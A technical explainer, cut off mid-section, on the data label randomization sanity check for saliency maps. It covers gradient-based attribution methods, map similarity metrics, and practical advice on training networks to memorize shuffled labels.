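# The data label randomization test for saliency maps

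## What the test asks and which methods it is applied to

The data label randomization test is a check on saliency maps, a common tool for explaining what a neural network does with a particular input. A saliency map is an array of scores, one per input feature (usually a pixel, for an image), meant to show how much each feature mattered to the network's output. To run the test, a researcher shuffles the labels of a training set, trains a network until it has memorized the shuffled labels, and compares its saliency maps with those of an otherwise identical network trained on the correct labels. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the test. It is now a standard entry in surveys of the field, such as *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, which lists it as a separate metric.

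Most of the work on the test concerns image classifiers. Given an image $x$, such a network computes a score $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$ and predicts the class with the highest score. An attribution method (also called a saliency method) takes the network and the image and returns a saliency map, usually for one chosen class. People draw the map as a heat map and look for the bright regions. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) mentions a typical use, in which a network predicts a medical condition from a scan and the map shows the doctor which part of the scan is behind the prediction.

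The doctor who uses the map this way assumes that it shows what the network has learned about the input-label relationship, which is the regularity in the training data that makes labels predictable from inputs. The data label randomization test checks this assumption.

This claim is hard to check directly because nobody has the correct map to compare against. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) acknowledge this in *SmoothGrad* and judge their maps by eye instead. Sundararajan and colleagues looked for an empirical evaluation that could distinguish a fault in the attribution method from a fault in the network, and found none. Judging by eye can also mislead. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, a classical image filter that uses no network or training data, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. A bright outline of a bird can therefore look like a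 good reason for the answer "bird" even if the network had no part in producing it.

The label test does not require a known correct map. The test is to change something that a good map must depend on and see whether the map changes too. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans. Suppose one network is trained on scans with their correct diagnoses, and a second on the same scans with diagnoses assigned at random. The random diagnoses are unrelated to anything visible in the scans, so the second network cannot learn the relationship between a scan and its correct diagnosis. If the explanation for a scan is the same for both networks, it never explained that relationship. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) repeats the argument with mammograms.

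### The test in five steps

1. Shuffle the labels. Leave every training input as it is and permute the labels among the inputs at random. Each class keeps as many examples as it had, but the input-label relationship is gone.
2. Retrain to memorization. Train the same architecture on the shuffled data until it fits nearly all of the labels. Adebayo and colleagues required more than 95% accuracy on the training set, and *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023) keeps the same bar for a later attribution method. No general pattern predicts these labels, so accuracy on new inputs stays at chance, and "memorization" here means fitting labels in just this way. The outcome is the permuted-label model; the network trained on the original labels is the true-label model.
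3. Compute maps from both models, with the same attribution method and on the same inputs. These should be held-out inputs, which neither model saw in training.
4. Measure how similar the two maps of each input are.
5. Judge. If the maps differ a lot, the method passes. If they hardly differ, it fails, since its output does not depend on the relationship that the shuffling destroyed.

Adebayo and colleagues give no numerical cut-off for the last step, so whoever runs the test has to decide what counts as "hardly differ". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a checklist for reporting, treats passing the test as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass and still be useless for the task at hand. For example, a procedure that ignored the network and returned new random numbers each time would pass.

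None of the steps is specific to images or saliency maps. *Unifying VXAI* notes that the test extends to any type of explanation that can be compared using a similarity measure, and lists a variant that randomizes only some of the labels.

### The attribution methods

Seven methods appear repeatedly in published runs of the test. All of them start from derivatives of the class score, and several differ from each other by only one multiplication or one changed rule.

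The gradient map is the simplest:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) motivate the gradient map with a linear model, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where the size of the weight $w_i$ measures how much pixel $i$ counts for class $c$. A deep network is far from linear, but near a given image it can be approximated by a linear function whose weights are the partial derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. A pixel therefore scores high when a tiny change to it would change the class score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues drop the signs of the derivatives and, for colour images, keep the largest value across the colour channels. Other users keep the signs, and this choice affects the comparison of maps.

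Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, element by element (written $\odot$):

$$E_{\text{grad}\odot\text{input}}(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

In a linear model, $w_i x_i$ is feature $i$'s contribution to the score, and Sundararajan and colleagues note that practitioners routinely inspect these products when debugging linear models. Smilkov and colleagues describe side effects of multiplying by the input. A pixel with value 0 gets a score of 0 however the network uses it, and a sharp edge in the image can create an edge in the map even where the gradient has none. In the label test, both models receive the same image, so the input factor is the same in both maps.

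Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, addresses a defect of the plain gradient. Their example is a function of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, as if $x$ had nothing to do with the output, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients picks a baseline input $\bar{x}$ that stands for the absence of any feature (a black image, say), adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

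$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\bar{x} + \alpha (x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x}\, d\alpha$$

In the example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the integral is 1/2 and the attribution is $2 \times 1/2 = 1$, exactly the rise in the output. This holds in general: the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property with the name of completeness. For a linear model with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients is the same thing as gradient times input. (Adebayo and colleagues print the linear case with an extra factor of 1/2. Completeness rules that factor out, but it would leave any ranking of pixels unchanged.)

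SmoothGrad averages the maps of $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} E(x + g_i), \qquad g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $E$ can be any of the other methods, though it is usually the gradient. Smilkov and colleagues found that partial derivatives fluctuate sharply between images that a person cannot tell apart, and they conjecture that this is why raw gradient maps look speckled. They recommend noise of about 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values and found little improvement beyond 50 copies. Adebayo and colleagues also tested VarGrad, a related method that takes the variance of the noisy maps instead of their average.

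Guided Backpropagation changes the way the derivative travels through the network. Most of the networks in question consist of layers of ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with 0. Computing a gradient means sending a signal backwards from the class score to the image, and at each ReLU the ordinary rule lets the signal through only if the unit's own input $z$ was positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, add a second condition, that the backward signal $R$ must be positive as well:

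$$R_{\text{passed on}} = R \cdot \mathbf{1}[z > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R > 0]$$

They designed the rule to get clean pictures of what activates a unit high in the network, and it gives much sharper images. They also state that the result is no longer a true gradient.

GradCAM works at a coarser level. The last convolutional layer of an image network outputs a stack of feature maps $A^k$, small grids that record where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each feature map by the average gradient of the class score over its $Z$ positions, add up the weighted maps and keep only the positive part:

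$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{GradCAM}} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

For the networks used in the test, GradCAM computes a 14 by 14 grid of scores. It needs the feature maps of a convolutional layer, so it does not apply to networks without one.

Guided GradCAM enlarges the GradCAM grid to the size of the image and multiplies it, element by element, by the Guided Backpropagation map:

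$$E_{\text{Guided GradCAM}} = E_{\text{GradCAM}} \odot E_{\text{GBP}}$$

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted maps as sharp as those from Guided Backpropagation but better at discriminating between classes. On a photograph of a dog and a cat, Guided Backpropagation produced nearly identical maps for "dog" and "cat". This was a reason to question how much such maps depend on the class, two years before anyone shuffled labels to test saliency maps.

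### Measuring how alike two maps are

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the scores and ignores their size. It ranks the pixels of each map from lowest score to highest, then computes the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. The result is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

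Researchers compute the rank correlation between two maps in two ways. Signed rank correlation uses the scores as they are. Absolute rank correlation drops the signs first, so it measures whether two maps rank pixels "in the same order of importance" (*Playing the network backward*, 2026). The two can give opposite results. If one map has the scores 4, −3, 2 and −1 and another has −4, 3, −2 and 1, every pixel that counts as evidence for the class in one map counts against it in the other. The signed correlation is then −1, but the absolute correlation is 1. The two measures are the same for GradCAM because its scores are never negative.

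The right version depends partly on the data. Smilkov and colleagues observe that in MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, the digits are always white, so a positive gradient has a constant meaning. This isn't true of ordinary photographs, because a dark ball on a bright background gives negative gradients, while a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones.

The structural similarity index, SSIM, comes from image processing and treats the maps as pictures. It slides a small window over both maps and compares, at each position, the average brightness, the contrast and the pattern:

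$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + k_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + k_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + k_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + k_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the scores in the window, $\sigma^2$ is their variance, and $\sigma_{ab}$ is the covariance of the two maps. The small constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ keep the denominator away from zero. The average over all windows is 1 for identical maps.

In their 2018 paper, Adebayo and colleagues computed SSIM only for maps of ImageNet photographs, on the grounds that it suits natural images. They ran the label test on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, so their label-test figures are all rank correlations. Surveys such as *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) tend to list SSIM among the paper's measures without saying which experiments used it.

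### Where the shuffling came from

Adebayo and colleagues took the idea of randomizing labels from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016); Moritz Hardt co-wrote both papers. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know why large networks do well on new data. They used a randomization test, a method from non-parametric statistics that compares a result on real data with the result on data whose structure the experimenter has deliberately destroyed. They trained standard architectures once on the true labels and once on random ones, and found that the networks could fit both. They were studying the networks themselves, whereas the label test uses the two networks to study an attribution method. The procedures also differ slightly, since Adebayo and colleagues permuted the existing labels, while Zhang and colleagues replaced them with random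 ones.

The 2018 paper also contains the parameter randomization test, which replaces some or all of a trained network's weights with random values, without retraining, and compares the maps from before and after. The label test instead trains again after removing the relationship between inputs and labels from the data, so both of the networks it compares have trained weights.

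## Training a network to memorize permuted labels

The label test relies on Zhang and colleagues' finding that ordinary image classifiers can fit random labels. Training succeeded without slowing down much, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

Most of their runs used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes of equal size, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The table gives their results without explicit regularization, that is, without the usual measures against overfitting, such as weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training.

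| Network | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

Random guessing among ten balanced classes gives 10% accuracy on average. With 10,000 test images, the standard deviation of that accuracy is about 0.3 percentage points ($\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9 / 10{,}000}$), so all four test accuracies on random labels are within about two standard deviations of chance. The real spread is probably a bit wider, because a network tends to assign similar test images to the same class.

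On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, the larger Inception v3 network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues used the same settings for true and random labels, and thought some tuning would probably have raised the training accuracy to 100%. The loss (the error that training minimizes) stayed flat for longer than with true labels and then fell quickly, so a flat loss in the first epochs (passes through the training data) is not a reason to abandon a run.

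The network is also usually large enough to memorize the labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with $2n + d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ inputs with $d$ features each. For their CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, $n = 50{,}000$ and $d = 2{,}352$, so about 102,000 weights are enough in principle. The smallest network in the table has 1.2 million. But the theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. The small AlexNet failed to converge on random labels when weight decay was on. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, found that fitting random labels takes a wider network and about three times as many epochs as fitting true ones.

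### Permuting the labels or drawing new ones

Adebayo and colleagues permute the labels, while Zhang and colleagues draw each new label uniformly from the list of classes. On a balanced dataset, the choice makes almost no difference. Drawing 50,000 labels from ten classes gives each class 5,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 67.

With unbalanced classes the choice matters. Take a medical dataset in which 90% of the patients are healthy and 10% are sick. Uniform drawing turns this into an even split. The network trained on the new labels then differs from the true-label model in two ways: it had no input-label relationship to learn, and it has learned that half of all patients are sick. If the maps differ, either change could be the reason. A permutation changes only which label goes with which scan. (Drawing new labels at the original rates of 90% and 10% comes to nearly the same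 thing.)

After the permutation, some inputs will still have a label of their own class. Reshuffling these until every label is wrong would be a mistake, as Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) explain in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, because a label that is guaranteed to be wrong carries information about the right one. An image labeled "dog" would certainly not be a dog, so features that distinguish dogs from other animals would help to predict the label. The extreme case is two balanced classes, where every healthy patient would be labeled sick and vice versa. The network would then learn the true relationship with the names swapped, and would score close to 0% on held-out inputs with true labels, where a memorizing network scores 50%.

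The shuffle should happen once, before training. Zhang and colleagues point out that a network can fit random labels because each image keeps the same label in every epoch. If the training code draws a new permutation each epoch, the network has no fixed labels to memorize.

The permutation should also cover the whole training set. In further runs, Zhang and colleagues gave each label a probability $p$ of being replaced with a random one. The networks still fitted these datasets perfectly, but test accuracy fell gradually and approached chance only as $p$ approached 1. At $p = 0.5$ with ten classes, 55% of the labels are still correct (the untouched half plus a tenth of the redrawn half), so the network can still learn most of the input-label relationship. In some runs, Stephenson and colleagues permuted half of the labels and found that the networks at first classified many of the mislabelled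 images correctly and only later memorized the wrong labels. A network trained on partly permuted labels therefore learns some of the real relationship as well as memorizing, whereas the standard test needs a network that could only memorize.

### Unbalanced classes

Let $p_c$ be the share of the training set that belongs to class $c$. After a random permutation, an input of class $c$ gets a label of class $c$ with probability $p_c$, so the expected share of labels that stay the same is

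$$\sum_c p_c^2$$

Shuffling the labels leaves about $10 \times 0.1^2 = 10\%$ of them unchanged when there are ten balanced classes. In the 90/10 medical data, about $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of patients keep their correct diagnosis.

Unbalanced classes make the 95% threshold for memorization easier to reach. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients are sick. After the shuffle, sick and healthy patients each have a 10% chance of the label "sick", so nothing in a scan predicts its label. But a network that ignores the scans and always answers "healthy" still fits 9,000 of the shuffled labels, or 90%. To reach 95%, it needs to fit only 500 of the 1,000 "sick" labels as well. With ten balanced classes, a constant answer fits 10% of the labels, and the network has to fit 94% of the rest to reach the same threshold. If the larger of two classes makes up 96% of the data, a constant answer passes with no memorization.

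The loss can mislead in the same way. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, a network that has learned only the class frequencies has a loss of 2.30 on ten balanced classes but 0.33 on the 90/10 data. Someone used to balanced datasets could easily mistake 0.33 for the loss of a network that has nearly finished training.

The remedy is to compute accuracy separately for each class and apply the threshold to each. In the example, the network would then have to fit at least 950 of the 1,000 "sick" labels.

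Per-class accuracy also helps check that the network is at chance on new inputs. On the 90/10 data, a network that labels a random 90% of new patients "healthy" is right 82% of the time, and one that labels every patient "healthy" is right 90% of the time, even though neither network's predictions depend on who is sick. The average of the two per-class accuracies is 50% in both cases. With $C$ classes, the expected average is $1/C$ for any network whose predictions are unrelated to the true labels, however often it predicts each class.

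### Weight decay, dropout and augmentation

Regularization is designed to make memorization harder, but how much harder depends on the network. On ImageNet, Inception v3 fitted 95.20% of the random labels without regularization, 87.81% with weight decay, and 91.18% with weight decay and dropout (which switches off randomly chosen units during training). Only the run without regularization would meet the 95% threshold. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the small Inception and the fully connected networks fitted the random labels perfectly even with weight decay.

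Later experimenters have often turned off weight decay when training on random labels. Stephenson and colleagues used no regularization. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) drops weight decay for its VGG network, an older convolutional design, and holds the learning rate constant in case a schedule would confound the results.

Data augmentation, which feeds the network randomly altered copies of the training images, is a bigger obstacle. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Without augmentation, the network fitted them about as fast as it fitted true labels. With random crops, flips, colour changes and blends of two images, the training loss did not improve for about 3,000 epochs and then suddenly fell. The network has much more to memorize because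 it must attach the same arbitrary label to every altered copy of an image, and in the process it learns features that would help with the true classes. The simplest option is to train without augmentation.

The true-label model should have the same settings as the permuted-label model, and turning off regularization can make it less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues switched off all explicit regularization, including augmentation, the test accuracy of true-label models fell from 89.05% to 85.75% for the small Inception on CIFAR-10, and from 77.84% to 59.80% for Inception v3 on ImageNet. People want explanations of the more accurate ImageNet classifier. A researcher can train the true-label model with and without regularization and compare the maps to get some idea of how much the settings alone change them.

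### When to stop

The 95% threshold is a convention, and others have used higher ones. Stephenson and colleagues trained until training accuracy passed 99%, or for 1,000 epochs if it did not. On CIFAR-10, a network that stops at 95% still fails to predict the shuffled label for 2,500 training images. Since fitting goes quickly once it has started, a stricter threshold usually adds little training time.

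How the researcher measures training accuracy can matter more than the threshold. Many training programs report a running average over the epoch, computed while dropout is active and the weights are still changing. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) compares this average with the network's accuracy at the end of each epoch, with dropout off, for small transformers (the architecture behind language models) trained on random labels. By the second measure, the networks reached 99% between two and fourteen times sooner. The second measure is the right one for the label test because the saliency maps are also computed after training, with dropout off. The same reasoning favours measuring accuracy on the unaltered images when training uses augmentation.

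Each run also needs a time limit and a rule for what happens when it reaches that limit. In the transformer experiments, 1,076 of 4,400 runs never reached 99%. A network that runs out of time has not memorized its labels, so its maps should not be compared as though it had.

### Starting from a pretrained network

Both networks described so far start from random weights. Many practical classifiers, especially medical ones, are instead pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on a smaller dataset. Shuffling the smaller dataset's labels does not affect the features learned in pretraining, which came from correct labels.

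Suppose someone fine-tunes an ImageNet network to classify bird species, once with true labels and once with permuted ones. ImageNet contains dozens of bird classes, so both networks start with good bird detectors, and the permuted-label model may well use them to tell its training images apart. If the maps of both networks highlight the bird, the attribution method could be correct in both cases. The similarity would then come from the bird detectors the networks share and would not be evidence against the method.

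Freezing the inherited layers and training only the last one makes this worse, because the two networks are then identical up to the last layer. It may also make memorization impossible. Zhang and colleagues note that a linear model can fit any labels if it has at least as many features as training examples. The last layer of a ResNet-50 receives 2,048 features, so with more than about 2,000 training images, it isn't guaranteed to fit every set of labels.

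Training from scratch avoids the ambiguity. If that takes too much compute, comparing a fine-tuned pair can still test the narrower question of whether the maps depend on what fine-tuning added.

### Matching the true-label model

Ideally, the two models differ only in their labels. Their architecture, optimizer, batch size and regularization are easy to match, but their amount of training is harder to match. In *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) trained one ResNet-50 on ImageNet and another, with identical settings, on a copy in which noise replaced the images. The network learned the real data in fewer epochs. They therefore plotted their measurements against training loss as well as epoch, to compare the networks at the same stage of fitting.

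The label test has the same problem. If both models stop when they reach 95% training accuracy, the true-label model has had far fewer updates. If both train for the same number of epochs, the true-label model keeps training long after it has fitted its data. The extra training can lower test accuracy. On ImageNet without regularization, Zhang and colleagues' true-label model peaked at 63.16% test accuracy and ended at 59.80%. On CIFAR-10, they saw no benefit from stopping early.

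A practical solution is to train both models for as long as the permuted-label model needs and save a copy of the true-label model when it first passes the threshold. The researcher can then compare maps from this copy with maps from the final true-label model. If they are nearly the same, training length is unlikely to explain a difference between the maps of the true-label and permuted-label models.

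### Checking the finished network

A network that has learned nothing scores at chance on new inputs, so chance accuracy there does not show that a network has memorized its training labels. In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* (2021), Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues assigned a random diagnosis to each of 100 Alzheimer's patients and 100 healthy people, then trained three networks on two-dimensional slices of their brain scans. When they kept each person's slices together in either the training set or the test set, test accuracy was between 49% and 53%, as expected with random labels. But training accuracy was only 63%, 69% and 84%, so none of the three networks would qualify as a permuted-label model.

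Underfitting like this can have several causes. Stephenson and colleagues found that training methods that worked on CIFAR-100 (images like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes) did not fully memorize Tiny ImageNet, a larger and more complex dataset, even after 1,000 epochs. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a recurrent network was too small to memorize all its data. A wider network, more epochs or less regularization may help, as long as the true-label model gets the same change.

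If test accuracy is clearly above chance, the labels were probably not shuffled properly. The program may have read the original labels from the file names, or permuted them only within small batches of a dataset sorted by class, which leaves most labels unchanged. Comparing the fraction of unchanged labels with $\sum_c p_c^2$ tests for this directly. Accuracy clearly below chance suggests that someone removed the unchanged labels.

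Overlap between the training and test sets is harder to detect. Yagis and colleagues also split their data by slice, which put slices of the same brain in both sets. Test accuracy on the random diagnoses then rose to between 94% and 96%, because the networks recognized the person and recalled the label. The leak was visible only because the test slices carried the random diagnoses too. If a researcher shuffles only the training labels and scores the network against the true diagnoses of the test slices, accuracy is about 50%, as it would be without the leak, because the recalled random label matches the true one about half the time. The maps would then come from inputs that the network had in effect memorized rather than from held-out inputs.

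Standard benchmarks have a milder form of the problem. In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) paired each test image with its closest training image and inspected the pairs by eye. They found that 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images have duplicates in the training set, mostly the same photograph with different colours, scaling or cropping. At 3.3%, the effect on an average over many maps should be small, but in scan data split by slice, the problem could affect every test image. Splitting scans by patient solves it, and Barz and Denzler have published CIFAR test sets in which new images replace the duplicates.

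## What a network learns from random labels

A model trained on permuted labels learns a good deal about the images, though nothing about how they relate to their true labels. Its early layers resemble those of the true-label model in some respects, but its predictions on new images depend heavily on its random initial weights. Both facts affect what the label test can show, because the test compares saliency maps from these two models.

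### Features that do not need meaningful labels

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found an early sign that fitting random labels is more than rote learning. They trained a fully connected network for a single epoch from 100 different starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 training examples. If the network learned every example independently, all examples would be equally hard and their error rates would differ only by chance, as they did when random noise replaced the images. With real images and random labels, some examples were easier than chance would explain, so the network must have used patterns that several images share.

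The paper is better known for showing that networks learn simple patterns before they fit noise. When 20% to 80% of the training labels were random, validation accuracy peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then fell as the network memorized the random labels. A fully permuted dataset has no such input-label pattern for the network to learn first.

Arpit and colleagues also counted the held-out images whose predicted class flips when each pixel changes by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little to see. Networks trained on random labels had many more such images than networks trained on true labels. A gradient map measures how the output responds to tiny changes in the pixels, so the maps of a permuted-label model may differ from those of a true-label model partly because the memorized function is rougher.

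Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, worked out what the first layer learns. Each unit in a convolutional first layer multiplies a small patch of the image by a set of weights called its filter. Patches of photographs vary much more in some directions than in others. Neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together, so the overall brightness of a patch varies a lot, while fine checkerboard patterns are rare. These directions are the principal components $v_i$, which are the eigenvectors of the patches' covariance matrix $\Sigma_x$, and each eigenvalue $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance along $v_i$.

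Maennel and colleagues proved that training on random labels gives the filters the same principal components as the data. If $\Sigma_w$ is the covariance matrix of the trained filters and the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_x$ are all different, then

$$\Sigma_x v_i = \sigma_i^2 v_i \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \Sigma_w v_i = \tau_i^2 v_i$$

Only the variances $\tau_i^2$ depend on the details of training. The proof assumes that the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and that the initial weights are distributed equally in all directions. By symmetry, training on random labels then can't single out any directions except those already distinguished in the data.

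Photographs are not Gaussian, but alignment was still close in experiments on CIFAR-10, with both true and random labels. In both cases, $\tau_i$ first rose with $\sigma_i$ and then fell. The proposed explanation is that a patch of 3 by 3 pixels contains almost no information about the image's class, so even true labels are nearly random relative to the patches the first layer processes.

The alignment is a property of the filters as a group. Maennel and colleagues trained 70 wide residual networks on random labels and found that the alignment wasn't obvious from individual filters. Two networks can have filters with the same statistics without sharing any filters.

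These statistics are useful for later training. A VGG16 network trained on 20,000 randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images then learned a new set of 25,000 images faster than a network starting from scratch, whether the new labels were true or random. This held even after the researchers rescaled the weights to their original size. In a small convolutional network, they reproduced nearly all of the gain by drawing new first-layer filters at random from a distribution with the learned covariance. They also built filters for three convolutional layers from image statistics alone, and these worked as well as three layers copied from a network trained on random labels. So the gain in later training speed came almost entirely from the image statistics these layers had learned.

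With a different initialization scale and number of random classes, training on random labels slowed later training on new labels. Once the labels changed, many units, especially in later layers, stopped responding to most images. Maennel and colleagues attribute this to the later layers having specialized to the first set of random labels.

### Data augmentation and useful features

Augmentation makes models trained on permuted labels much more like those trained on true labels. Anagnostidis and colleagues measured this with a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal features as input. Their nearest-neighbour probe finds the 20 training images whose features are closest to those of a test image and predicts the most common true class among them. If the probe can predict the true class from the features of a network trained on random labels, those features contain information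 about the true class. The table gives the probe's accuracy on the features just before the last few layers of a ResNet18.

| Training of the network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 40.6% | 16.6% | 4.6% |
| Random labels | 12.4% | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| Random labels, augmentation | 76.2% | 42.7% | 33.4% |
| True labels | 83.6% | 50.5% | 38.3% |
| True labels, augmentation | 91.3% | 68.2% | 46.6% |

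Without augmentation, memorizing random labels destroyed most of the information about the true classes that even an untrained network provides. With augmentation, a probe for the true classes came within eight percentage points of its accuracy on a network trained on true labels without augmentation. This network still fitted the random labels perfectly, but did so only in its last layers. A probe for the random labels was hardly better than guessing until those layers, where it suddenly became accurate and the probe for the true classes dropped to chance.

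Anagnostidis and colleagues suggest that the network learns similar features for all altered copies of an image, so that it needs to memorize only one label per image. They measured the distance between the features of two copies of an image relative to the distance between those of different images. After training with augmentation, the ratio was 0.680 for random labels and 0.691 for true labels. For random labels without augmentation, it was 0.989, meaning that copies of one image were almost as far apart as different images.

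The useful features came from the close resemblance between altered copies of a single photograph, not from extra examples of each true class. To test this, the researchers took 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and, in place of altered copies, grouped each with 50 different photographs of the same true class, all 50 sharing one random label. The probe then reached only 12.4%, compared with 54.7% for ordinary augmentation of the same 1,000 images.

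### One way to learn, many ways to memorize

Networks that share features do not necessarily make the same predictions. In *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, Gu and Tresp (2019) compared four networks trained on CIFAR-10: two VGG11 networks with different random seeds, a slightly deeper VGG13 and a ResNet32. For each class, they searched for images to which the first VGG11 gave the highest score. They kept the images realistic by using a generative adversarial network, which produces pictures that resemble its training data. They then gave these images to the other three networks and measured how far the class probabilities diverged.

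Networks trained on true labels gave almost the same probabilities whatever their seed or architecture, while those trained on random labels diverged widely, even the two that differed only in their seed. With partly random labels, the divergence grew with the share of random labels. The true-label networks had weight decay and the others did not, but adding weight decay or augmentation to the training on random labels did not bring those networks closer together.

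Attri and Guth studied the same contrast with many more networks. They trained 20 convolutional networks on the true CIFAR-10 labels, 20 on random labels, and 20 on images of random pixels. Each network had three convolutional layers and one hidden layer of 1,024 units, and training used no augmentation. The 20 random-label networks all had the same images and labels, so any differences between them came from initialization.

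To measure disagreement, Attri and Guth used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let $p_m$ be the class probabilities that network $m$ assigns to an image, $\bar p$ their average over the $M$ networks, and $H$ the entropy, which is 0 for a certain prediction and largest when all classes are equally likely. Then

$$\text{JSD} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

If every network assigns probability 1 to the same class, both terms are 0. If every network assigns probability 1 to a single class but those classes are spread evenly over ten, the second term is still 0 and the first is $\log 10$, the maximum. Uncertain predictions also give a score of 0 if they are the same for every network.

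With true labels, disagreement between the networks stayed low on both training and held-out images. With random labels, their predictions diverged for a while during training and then matched almost perfectly on the training images. On held-out images, their predictions became increasingly confident but disagreed more, and accuracy stayed near chance. For a held-out photograph of a bird, one network trained on random labels may assign almost all its probability to "truck" and another to "frog".

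Attri and Guth calculated how much 20 equally confident networks would disagree if each chose its class at random. Networks trained on random pixels came close to this level on new random-pixel images, but networks trained on photographs with random labels stayed below it. Their predictions therefore had some common tendency, perhaps because the networks had similar features. The comparison has no significance test and covers only one small architecture and one set of random labels.

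### Width and training time

Attri and Guth also varied the width of the network and the number of training images. With a fixed batch size, the width needed to fit random labels grew roughly as the number of images to the power 0.4, so doubling the dataset required about a third more width. For true labels, the exponent was between 0.2 and 0.4. A network that is barely wide enough to fit the true labels may therefore be too narrow to use as a permuted-label model.

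Training time produced a surprise. If a network memorized each image independently, the number of times it had to see an image would not depend on how many others there were. But this number fell as the dataset grew. For networks of a fixed width, the epochs needed to reach 95% training accuracy on $n$ images followed

$$t_{95}(n) = a + \frac{b}{n}$$

with $a$ about 10.3 for true labels and 34.7 for random ones, and $b$ about 75,000 for both. On all 50,000 images, that comes to about 12 epochs for true labels and 36 for random ones. On 3,125 images, it is about 34 and 59. Anyone who runs the label test on a small dataset should therefore allow more epochs than results on full benchmarks would suggest, though each epoch is much shorter.

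Arpit and colleagues had found the opposite in their fully connected networks, where larger datasets took more epochs to fit, especially when noise replaced the images. The two studies used different architectures and training settings, and each point on Attri and Guth's curves is a single run, so it is not clear which result would hold for another network. Attri and Guth's result also depends on the batch size. When they increased the batch size and learning rate along with the dataset, random-pixel images no longer became easier to memorize, and the networks failed to fit the larger sets within 100 epochs.

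### True labels in memorizing networks

A permuted-label model classifies held-out images at chance, but its hidden layers may still contain information about the images' true classes. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for this information with a geometric probe. For each class, they found the subspace that contains 99% of the variation in a layer's outputs for that class's training images. The probe assigns a new image to the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with the image's output vector.

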